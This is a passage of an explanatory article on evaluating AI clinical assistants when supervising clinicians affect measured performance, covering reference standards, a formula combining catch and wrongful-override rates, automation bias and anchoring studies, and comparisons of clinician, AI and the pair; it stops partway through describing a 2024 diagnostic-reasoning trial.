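# Evaluating AI clinical assistants when measured performance depends on the supervising clinician

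## What is measured when a clinician supervises an AI assistant

An AI clinical assistant is software that proposes or carries out part of a clinical task, such as a diagnosis, a draft note, a reply to a patient or a prescription renewal. It usually works under a supervising clinician, a licensed professional who can accept, change or reject what it proposes. When a hospital or regulator asks how well an assistant performs, it often gets a figure for the supervised workflow, in which the assistant and the clinician handle each case together and evaluators score only the final decision. That figure depends partly on the clinician, so it can be high for a mediocre assistant with a careful supervisor, or low for a good assistant whose supervisor is careless or overconfident.

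*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients by text chat, in 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. AMIE took each patient's history without offering any diagnosis or advice, then wrote a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician read the file, edited it where needed, and either approved the message or called for a follow-up consultation. Independent physicians then rated the note, edits and decision together. The combined work scored 68.3% for overall quality when AMIE did the interviewing and drafting, 43.3% when nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, and 35.0% when early-career physicians did.

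The 68.3% reflects the supervising physicians' edits as well as AMIE's drafts. Vedadi and colleagues also collected ratings of the drafts before editing. Of the 60 AMIE scenarios, the edits improved diagnostic quality in about 4 (6.7%), lowered it in about 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in about 43. On balance, the supervisors made the diagnoses somewhat worse, which could not be seen from the signed notes alone. The size of the effect deserves some caution, since the patients were actors, the workflow was new, and Vedadi and colleagues think their design probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

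### Kinds of assistant, and when the clinician checks

History taking like AMIE's is one of several jobs that clinics now give to software. Another is image reading, where the assistant marks or classifies a scan and a specialist decides what it shows. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* cites the familiar example of breast screening, in which some programmes found that one radiologist working with AI detected cancer as well as the usual two, with less work.

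A diagnostic assistant advises on a case that a clinician is already handling. AI Consult, which the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health uses, runs a clinician's typed notes through OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a boy she referred to a specialist because of an alert. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The alert could help the boy only if she acted on it, so any score based on his outcome measures her response as well as the assistant's advice.

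Drafting assistants write notes and messages, in some cases from a recording of the visit. The source of a mistake in the finished note is hard to trace. In the 2026 viewpoint *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, Biro, Pines and colleagues, two of them from the vendor Suki, observe that an inaccurate note may come from the model's training data, a screen that makes the note hard for the clinician to review, or poor audio in the room.

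Prescription renewal goes furthest towards letting software finish the task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to automate routine renewals that follow guidelines. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) sets out two arrangements for checking it. At first, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy (prior review). If that phase shows consistent safety, renewals are instead checked soon after they go out (later review). The same physician could spot the same mistakes under both arrangements. Under later review, those mistakes can still be corrected, but the patient may already have the pills.

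Under either arrangement, the assistant may also escalate a case, which means handing it to a clinician instead of deciding it. An assistant that escalates every hard case will have a low error rate on the cases it keeps.

### What counts as right

Any error rate needs a reference standard, an independent judgement or outcome against which evaluators count a decision as right or wrong. An evaluator who uses the supervisor's signature as that standard assumes that the clinician is always right, and measures the agreement rate, the share of the assistant's proposals that the reviewing clinician accepts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the related point that alignment with the AI does not show whether the person was correct or how the advice affected them.

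A reference diagnosis can be influenced by the AI under evaluation even when the reviewers who set it haven't seen the AI's output. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE on real patients at a Boston primary care practice. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included that diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases. But in 52 of the 98, no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, and the chart often contained little more than the presumption of the treating clinician, who had received AMIE's list before the visit.

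So some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence on the clinician. AMIE's accuracy trended higher in the untested cases, which is consistent with such influence, but untested complaints also tend to be simple and clear up by themselves, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The influence was also limited, because 16 of the 60 clinician survey responses reported no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand.

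The choice of standard can also change whether a tool appears to help. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 9,347 patients in the main analysis. Experts who read a sample of 2,000 records preferred the notes of clinicians with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. Yet treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. Both results describe the supervised workflow, but the first is based on expert opinion of the records and the second on what happened to the patients. Since most patients in primary care get better anyway, patient outcomes leave much less room for an improvement to show.

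### Reliability and independence

People discussing whether an assistant "works" tend to conflate its reliability with its independence. Reliability is how often the output is right, and how consistent that is across cases and sites. Consistency depends on case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patients and problems in a caseload. An assistant that does well on sore throats and badly on chest pain will have different averages in clinics that see those problems in different proportions. Independence is how much of that reliability remains without the supervisor. A supervised workflow can be very reliable even when the assistant has almost no independence, because the clinician is quietly correcting its errors.

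The supervised score alone can't measure independence. The natural comparisons are with the clinician alone and the AI alone on the same cases, and a later section works through this three-way comparison. Researchers often use a reader study, an experiment in which several clinicians judge a common set of cases, often with and without AI. In live care, they can use a silent trial, which runs the assistant on real cases but hides its output from the people giving care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of AI Consult funded by OpenAI, did this for its comparison group, logging the alerts the software would have raised without showing them. Even a silent trial doesn't entirely remove the clinician's influence. AI Consult, for example, reads what the clinician typed, so a thorough note gives it more information.

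The Boston trial shows another way the supervisor can affect the result. A physician watched every AMIE chat live and never had to stop one under the study's safety criteria. This result applies to AMIE with a physician standing by, rather than AMIE alone. The same physicians talked to each patient straight afterwards, with instructions to correct any errors, and Brodeur and colleagues report that they stepped in with remarks on three occasions, once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

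*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, and that contests between AI and physicians reveal little about clinical use. This seems right for a hospital that intends to keep the same clinicians, caseload and review time, which needs only a combined score for clinicians and assistant together. If the hospital wants to change the supervision, say by checking fewer cases or giving the checking to junior staff, that score no longer applies, and the hospital can't work out the new one without measuring the assistant separately. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), a study of AI support for difficult cancer cases, favors evaluating the system's support and the physician's final strategy separately.

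### A formula for the final error rate

Two quantities describe the clinician's effect on the score. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the assistant's errors that the clinician replaces with a correct decision. The wrongful override rate, *v*, is the share of the assistant's correct proposals that the clinician replaces with a wrong decision. The error rate of the AI alone is *e*.

A final decision can be wrong in two ways. The AI errs, with probability *e*, and the clinician fails to catch it, with probability 1 − *c*. Or the AI is right, with probability 1 − *e*, and the clinician overrides it wrongly, with probability *v*. No case can fall under both, so the probabilities add:

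**final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*v***

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it, lowers *c* and so raises the first term. The second term gets less attention, but supervision can do harm through it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a cross-disciplinary seminar on human oversight, covers both terms by requiring effective oversight to reduce the risks from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

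Suppose two clinicians supervise an assistant that errs in 10% of cases. The numbers in this example are invented, and the next section covers the evidence on real catch rates.

| Out of 1,000 cases, with the AI wrong in 100 | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *c* | 80% | 30% |
| Wrongful override rate, *v* | 2% | 5% |
| AI errors that get through | 20 | 70 |
| Correct proposals wrongly overridden | 18 | 45 |
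| Final errors | 38 (3.8%) | 115 (11.5%) |
| Agreement rate | 90.2% | 92.5% |

The assistant is identical in both columns, but the final error rate differs by a factor of three. Supervisor B's patients would do better with the AI alone, which has an error rate of 10%. B accepts more of the assistant's proposals than A does, mostly because B lets more errors through, so a hospital that tracked only the agreement rate would wrongly conclude that the assistant was doing slightly better under B.

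The combined score can also rank assistants in the wrong order. If supervisor A works with a much worse assistant, one that errs in 30% of cases, the final error rate is 7.4%, which is still lower than the 11.5% of the better assistant under B. No assistant could bring B's final error rate below 5%, because B would still override 5% of correct proposals.

Supervision lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds, that is, if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*v*. With an assistant that errs in 10% of cases, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the wrongful override rate. Supervisor A's catch rate is forty times the wrongful override rate, and supervisor B's is six times. The requirement gets stricter as assistants improve. At an AI error rate of 1%, the catch rate has to be more than 99 times the wrongful override rate, and supervisor A, with unchanged habits, would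 raise the error rate from 1% to about 2.2%. Habits probably would change, since people tend to override less when they see fewer mistakes, but improvements in the assistant still make it harder for supervision to reduce errors. This may be part of what happened when experienced physicians edited AMIE's drafts.

### Where the formula simplifies

The formula assumes that each case has one right answer, but in medicine there often isn't one. Korom and colleagues had two physicians independently rate each of 1,387 visits from their study, and measured how far the pairs agreed on whether a clinically meaningful error was present. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations. With agreement that low, *e*, *c* and *v* all depend on who rates the cases, and experts may disagree about whether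 an override was a catch or a wrongful override.

It also assumes that every catch ends in a correct decision. This is true by definition, because the catch rate *c* counts only errors that the clinician replaces with the right answer. However, hospital records usually show rejections, and a clinician can reject a wrong proposal in favour of another wrong one. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an October 2026 reader study of ear images, clinicians rejected the AI's advice 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of those cases. Some of the other 71 were rejections of correct advice, and some may have replaced one error with another. Using the rejection rate as *c* in the formula will therefore overrate the supervisor.

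We also cannot tell from *c* and *v* what the clinician would have decided unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a finer scheme that records the person's initial decision before the advice appears, and counts over-reliance only when the person abandons a correct initial decision for wrong advice. This scheme is more informative, but it can't be used when the clinician opens a finished draft, because the clinician never makes an initial decision.

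*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) builds a simulation on a special case of the formula. If *R* is the probability that the clinician follows the AI and *p* is the clinician's accuracy when deciding independently, the expected error is *eR* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*). This is the formula with *c* = (1 − *R*)*p* and *v* = (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*). It assumes that the clinician follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, and is equally accurate on both kinds of case. Under these assumptions, supervisor A would have to decide 82% of cases from scratch and get nearly 98% of them right, which is most of the work the assistant was supposed to save. A clinician who can tell which proposals look suspicious could reach the same catch rate with far less effort.

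## How clinicians accept, correct and override AI advice

A supervising clinician's catch rate and wrongful override rate result from several steps. The clinician forms a view of the case, sees the assistant's advice, may notice that the two disagree, may check, and then decides. An AI error can go uncorrected because of a failure at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which step failed. For example, a warning on the screen may help a clinician who never noticed a disagreement, but it does much less for one who noticed it and couldn't find out which view was right.

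### The steps between advice and decision

Anchoring is the tendency for a first suggestion or number to influence later judgements, so the order in which clinicians form their own view and see the AI's advice can affect their decisions. A radiologist who sees the AI's mark before reading a scan will tend to start from that mark, whereas one who reads the scan first has her own reading to compare with it. Anchoring often occurs together with automation bias, but it can also lead clinicians to stick with their own first reading and override advice they should have taken.

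*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI support affects diagnosis, describes a conceptual ideal of good supervision. Clinicians would first work out their own possible diagnoses, then weigh the AI's answer as one clue among several and look into any conflict between its answer and theirs. Sánchez notes that nobody has shown that clinicians who work this way get better results for patients.

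Clinicians who disagree with AI advice need something to check it against. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) examined how physicians perceive the diagnostic reasoning of large language models. Physicians were often sceptical because they couldn't see how the model had gathered the evidence for its conclusion. The obvious remedy is to have the model cite its sources.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that citations help physicians correct their own errors but also lead them to abandon right answers. Forty-six physicians answered questions with 70.8% accuracy unaided and 82.6% with a language model. They also judged whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. When a physician was wrong unaided and the model was right, the physician adopted the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When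 the physician was right unaided and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% with one.

So supporting citations were associated with greater deference to the model, whether or not it was right. Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right when it and the physician disagree. Among disagreements in which one of the two is right, these figures imply that supporting citations lead to more correct final answers if the model is right in more than about 57%. If the model is right in 80% of these disagreements, the physician ends up with the correct answer in about 69 of 100 with a supporting citation and 46 without. If it is right in only 40%, the figures are 52 and 69. The effect of the citations themselves may be smaller than this, because the physicians judged for themselves what counted as support, and those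 who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it.

Other kinds of explanation don't reliably fix the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

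### What happens when the advice is wrong

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias in image reading, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they presented as an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, Sánchez reports, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

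These figures measure the catch rate almost directly and imply a wrongful override rate of about 20%. With an AI error rate of 30%, the formula for the final error rate gives about 38% for the inexperienced radiologists and 30% for the very experienced. So the very experienced radiologists did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion, and the inexperienced ones did worse.

This result is alarming, but it may not carry over to a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using an AI, and the 30% error rate is much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. It's unclear which way this biases the result. Radiologists might be even less watchful with a system that rarely fails, because they would have less reason to be suspicious. But the readers had only one experiment in which to learn how far to trust the system, and they might form quite different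 habits over months of use.

Language models add a difficulty because they give fluent reasoning for wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given errors and 90.5% in the other group.

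These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases contained no error and not everyone looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The adjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 37 points. This assumption may be wrong, since a physician who spots one error may distrust the other recommendations too. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice, but not how either compares with no advice.

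The same group then tried to reduce the effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

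This is encouraging, since the cues target the point where a clinician fails to notice that something is wrong. But planted errors are probably easier for other models to flag than natural ones. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for three independent models to agree with them. When a model makes its own mistake, models with similar training data may well make it too, and the light would stay green.

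#### When errors are rare

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which the AI gave an incorrect prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Pathologists went from a correct diagnosis without AI to an incorrect one with it in 32 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous AI answer. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong.

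The second figure is more relevant for judging a supervisor, but subtracting it from one doesn't give the catch rate. In some of the 120 observations, the pathologist would also have been wrong without the AI, and those uncaught errors don't count as harm from the AI. The trial's 0.2% rate of harm depends on both how rarely the AI erred and how the pathologists handled its errors. If the same AI erred more often in another hospital, the rate would rise even if the pathologists were just as careful.

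*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathology experts. The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they followed advice that fell on the other side of a 25% threshold from their initial estimate. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The 7% is those 38 cases out of all 560 assessments, including the ones in which the AI was right, so the rate would be higher if only assessments with wrong advice were counted. Under time pressure the rate was roughly the same, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. These figures are descriptive and were not formally tested, because few observations remained after filtering.

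Errors are harder to find outside experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes from those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which the paper calls "compelling evidence" that physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. This seems too strong. The test would detect a systematic change in how physicians write and decide, but it would probably miss a physician who normally thinks independently and adopts a wrong diagnosis in one case out of fifty. Such cases are the main worry about automation bias.

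#### Drafts

A physician who receives an AI-drafted reply may read it before thinking about what to answer, and then has no independent view to compare it with. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, and planted errors in four of the drafts. Most physicians missed most of the errors, and between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited.

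Clinicians have to act to accept a diagnostic suggestion, such as by changing an order or writing down a diagnosis, whereas accepting a drafted message is the default and correcting it takes work. A high agreement rate is therefore even weaker evidence of quality for drafted messages than for diagnoses.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians also lose much of the benefit of correct advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, air leaked into the space around the lung. The doctors first said whether they saw one, then saw the same image with the AI's annotation, and said whether they would order a CT scan. The researchers used only images on which the AI was correct.

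In 339 responses to the subtle cases, the doctor initially saw no pneumothorax. After the alert, the doctor decided to order a CT in 211 of these (62.2%). In the other 128 (38%), the doctor ordered no scan, although the AI had drawn a box around the right spot. The second question asked about the scan, not the diagnosis, so some of these doctors may have believed the alert and felt that they no longer needed a CT. About 30% of all responses contained combinations that Cırıl and colleagues call logically conflicting, which suggests that the question confused people. So 38% is probably an upper bound on how often the doctors disregarded a correct alert.

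In prostate MRI, both experienced and inexperienced readers left most of their scores unchanged after seeing AI results. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, had six readers score the scans of 100 patients, first without AI and then immediately with a commercial AI system. They measured how well the readers' scores separated patients with clinically significant cancer from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readers achieved 0.86 without AI and 0.87 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

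In the study by Ponsiglione and colleagues, readers changed only 35 of their 600 scores for how suspicious the scan looked. The paper reports whether the patient had significant cancer for 23 of those changes, of which 11 were in the right direction and 12 in the wrong one. Readers downgraded 15 cases, 5 of which were significant cancers, and upgraded 8 from a low score, only 1 of which was a significant cancer.

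The study's design may have contributed to the null result, which doesn't necessarily mean that the AI wasn't useful. A reader who has just committed to a score and sees the AI's output a moment later has good reason to keep that score. Ponsiglione and colleagues point out that an earlier study found that the same AI platform increased agreement between readers. That study left a gap between the reading sessions, though it also differed in other ways, including its reference standard. A hospital that saw only the 0.87 could mistake it for evidence about the AI, when it mostly reflects what the readers would have scored anyway.

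### Differences between clinicians

In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a wider gap, in percentage points, among trainees. Twenty radiology residents read 15 written descriptions of breast imaging findings, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimate was either reasonable or deliberately wrong by at least 33 percentage points. Early-stage residents recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For advanced residents, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. When the patient had cancer, wrong estimates cut the early-stage residents'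 accuracy from 92% to 48%.

Asked to rate their confidence in the AI from 1 to 5, the early-stage residents gave a median of 4 for the reasonable estimates and 3 for the wrong ones, while the advanced residents gave medians of 5 and 1. The early-stage residents seem to have felt some doubt about the wrong estimates but not enough to act on it, perhaps because they weren't sure of the alternative, so reminding them to be sceptical wouldn't obviously have helped. Sánchez makes a similar point about diagnosis in general, where gaps in knowledge cause about as much error as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

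Junior clinicians may also gain the most from right advice, since they make more mistakes that it can correct. Cırıl and colleagues cite several reader studies of chest X-rays in which AI had stronger effects on junior readers. The experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues can't confirm this, because no participant judged the cases without AI. If both tendencies hold, having junior staff check the advice makes the supervised workflow more dependent on the assistant, whether its advice is right or wrong. The combined score would then look fine until the assistant started making more errors.

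*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu et al., 2024) is the largest study of whether experience predicts who benefits from AI assistance. It covered 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited, and radiologists who did worse unaided did not consistently gain more.

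These results are less contradictory than they look. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared trainees who had learned the task with trainees who mostly hadn't, and gave them large, deliberate errors. Yu and colleagues studied practising radiologists working with a real AI. Among people who can all do the job, years in practice may have little to do with how well they tell good suggestions from bad ones on a particular kind of image. Evidence from other specialties is thin. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians and found no significant effect of seniority on how much the AI helped. However, the paper cautions that the study may have been too small to detect an effect, and it included no junior physicians.

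*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues showing that clinicians may report scepticism towards AI advice and still rely on it in practice. Asking clinicians how far they trust the AI is therefore not enough to show how often they catch its errors. A hospital that wants to know this probably has to test its supervising clinicians on cases with known errors, and test enough of them that one unusually careful person doesn't determine the result.

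### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

If anchoring causes much of the trouble, asking clinicians to commit to a view before they see the advice should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them internists, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case and described where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 first wrote down their answers using ordinary references such as PubMed, then gave the case and their answers to the AI, after which they could revise their answers.

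| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Overall diagnostic score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who discussed a case with the AI beyond the required steps | 89% | 67% |

Physicians without AI scored 75%, based on the AI-second group's initial answers, so both orders beat working alone. The 3-percentage-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the parts that would affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

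Anchoring would produce this result when the AI is good, even though the result seems to go against the advice to think first. The AI alone averaged 87% on these cases, so its answer was usually a better starting point than the physician's own. Anchoring would presumably have hurt physicians if the AI had been wrong more often. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, whereas Everett and colleagues planted none. The two trials may well have measured the same willingness to follow the AI, even though it appears beneficial in Everett's trial and dangerous in Qazi's.

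In the AI-second order, the physician's initial diagnoses influenced the AI's supposedly independent list, even though the model had instructions to disregard them. The physicians could not have seen this influence. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of AI-second cases, where the AI had received the physician's answers together with the case, and in 3% of AI-first cases.

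An AI second opinion can partly repeat the clinician's own view if the software sees that view first. Such a system will have a high agreement rate, and the clinician will find it reassuring, but it is less likely to raise a diagnosis the clinician missed, which is the reason for asking for a second opinion. A hospital could avoid much of this by having the software analyse the case before it receives the clinician's view, and showing the result only after the clinician has committed to an answer. Everett's trial didn't include that arrangement.

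The AI-second group still improved on balance. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion, and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues rightly describe the trial as exploratory. The physicians were volunteers, who probably liked AI more than most physicians do, and the written cases left out the work of gathering information from a patient. The groups also differed in more than order, because the comparison of the two analyses appeared automatically in the AI-second group but was optional in the other.

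A smaller study in sleep medicine tested the same choice on a task closer to daily work. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings, either with AI suggestions from the start or by scoring alone and then using the AI to check the result. The scorers counted awakenings more accurately when they used the AI as a later check. When the software also gave reasons for its suggestions, this check improved the detection of individual awakenings by a median of about 30% compared with suggestions without reasons. But each condition used a different patient's recording, and by the study's main measure the AI was most accurate on the recording used for checks with reasons, which may account for part of the gain.

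Most of the scorers preferred to have the AI from the start, which was also faster. Hospitals will also have to choose whether clinicians see the AI's advice from the start or form their own view first, which takes time. Hospitals often buy the assistant to save time.

### Reviewing an AI's history and plan

In the trials above, clinicians had the facts of the case and could work out an answer for themselves. In the study of AMIE by Vedadi and colleagues, the AI also collected the facts, and the supervising physician saw the case only after the AI had finished the interview and the paperwork.

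This arrangement combines most of the difficulties in the experiments above. The physician sees the AI's conclusion before forming a view, as in Everett's AI-first group. The plan and message are finished drafts, so approving them takes less work than changing them. Checking is also harder, because the note doesn't show which questions AMIE failed to ask, and the physician has to think of them unprompted. The physician could request a follow-up consultation instead of approving the message, but that would lose much of the time saved.

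When the physicians' edits changed the quality of a diagnosis, they lowered it about three times as often as they raised it, so oversight did not reliably improve the result. Automation bias can't explain this, because a physician who defers to the AI leaves the draft alone. In the formula's terms, the harmful edits point to wrongful overrides.

Vedadi and colleagues emphasize the unfamiliar workflow. The supervising physicians had no training in it, and reviewing a complete case file written by software is different from seeing a patient or supervising a colleague whose strengths and weaknesses they know. The human clinicians in the comparison groups had a similar handicap. They had to take histories under AMIE's rules, without offering the patient any diagnosis or advice, which is not how they normally work, so Vedadi and colleagues don't treat these clinicians' lower scores as a measure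 of clinical ability.

Lack of training is a plausible explanation, and a hopeful one, since hospitals can provide training. But Qazi's physicians had 20 hours of training in AI and still followed the AI's errors. Their course covered AI in general, so supervisors may need practice with one particular assistant and quick feedback on which of their edits were mistakes. A second explanation is that AMIE's drafts were already good enough that most changes were likely to make them worse. In that case, training would help only if it taught physicians which drafts to leave alone.

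## Comparing the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together

The claim that AI helps doctors usually means that doctors made better decisions with an assistant than without one. This isn't enough to justify keeping the pairing, because the AI alone might have done better still. For example, doctors who follow an excellent assistant's advice half the time will improve, but less than if they always followed it.

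A hospital therefore needs to compare the supervised workflow with both the clinician working without the assistant and the AI working with nobody checking it, on the same kind of cases. The gain over each alternative is the supervised workflow's performance minus that alternative's performance. The pairing is the best of the three options only if both gains are positive.

Supervisor B, from the invented example in the first section, had a final error rate of 11.5% with an assistant that errs in 10% of cases. If B errs in 20% of cases alone, the gain over the clinician is 8.5 percentage points and the gain over the AI is −1.5. A study that compared B with and without the assistant would correctly report a large benefit, but it would not show that B's review made the AI's decisions slightly worse. The opposite can happen with Supervisor A, who had a final error rate of 7.4% with an assistant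 that errs in 30% of cases. If A errs in only 5% of cases alone, A's review greatly improves on the AI, but patients would do better if A worked without the assistant.

### When review improves on the AI alone

Subtracting the final error rate from the AI's own error rate *e* gives the gain over the AI alone, in terms of the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *v*:

**gain over the AI alone = *ec* − (1 − *e*)*v***

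The gain is positive only if *ec* exceeds (1 − *e*)*v*, the condition given in the first section, so the catch rate has to exceed *v*(1 − *e*)/*e*. With a wrongful override rate of 2%, the break-even catch rates are:

| AI error rate, *e* | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | 198% (impossible) |

If the AI errs in 10% of cases, even a fairly inattentive clinician can improve the results, but if it errs in only 1%, a clinician who caught every error would make them worse. Such a clinician improves the results only when the AI's error rate is above *v*/(1 + *v*), which is just under 2% in this example.

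The table holds *v* at 2% however good the assistant gets. A constant *v* is plausible if clinicians override whenever their own reading differs from the AI's, because the rate then depends mostly on how often their own readings are wrong. If growing trust makes clinicians override less, review can still help. With an AI error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 80%, review helps if *v* is below about 0.8%. But the same trust may also lower the catch rate.

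A hospital could also lower *v* by having clinicians review fewer cases. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and 8 of them fall among 100 cases that look difficult. A clinician who reviews only those 100, with a catch rate of 80% and a wrongful override rate of 2%, removes about 6 errors and adds about 2. If the same clinician reviewed all 1,000, they would remove 8 errors and add about 20. This approach depends on the hospital being able to tell in advance which cases are difficult.

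The break-even condition also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If the errors that clinicians catch are worse than the ones they introduce, review can reduce harm while increasing the number of errors. At an AI error rate of 1%, a catch rate of 80% and a wrongful override rate of 2%, review reduces total harm if the average caught error would have been at least 2.5 times as harmful as the average wrongful override. This could easily be true if most wrongful overrides lead only to an unneeded blood test.

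### What the comparisons have found

Much of the interest in the gain over the AI alone goes back to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual references, and the other half could use only the references. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

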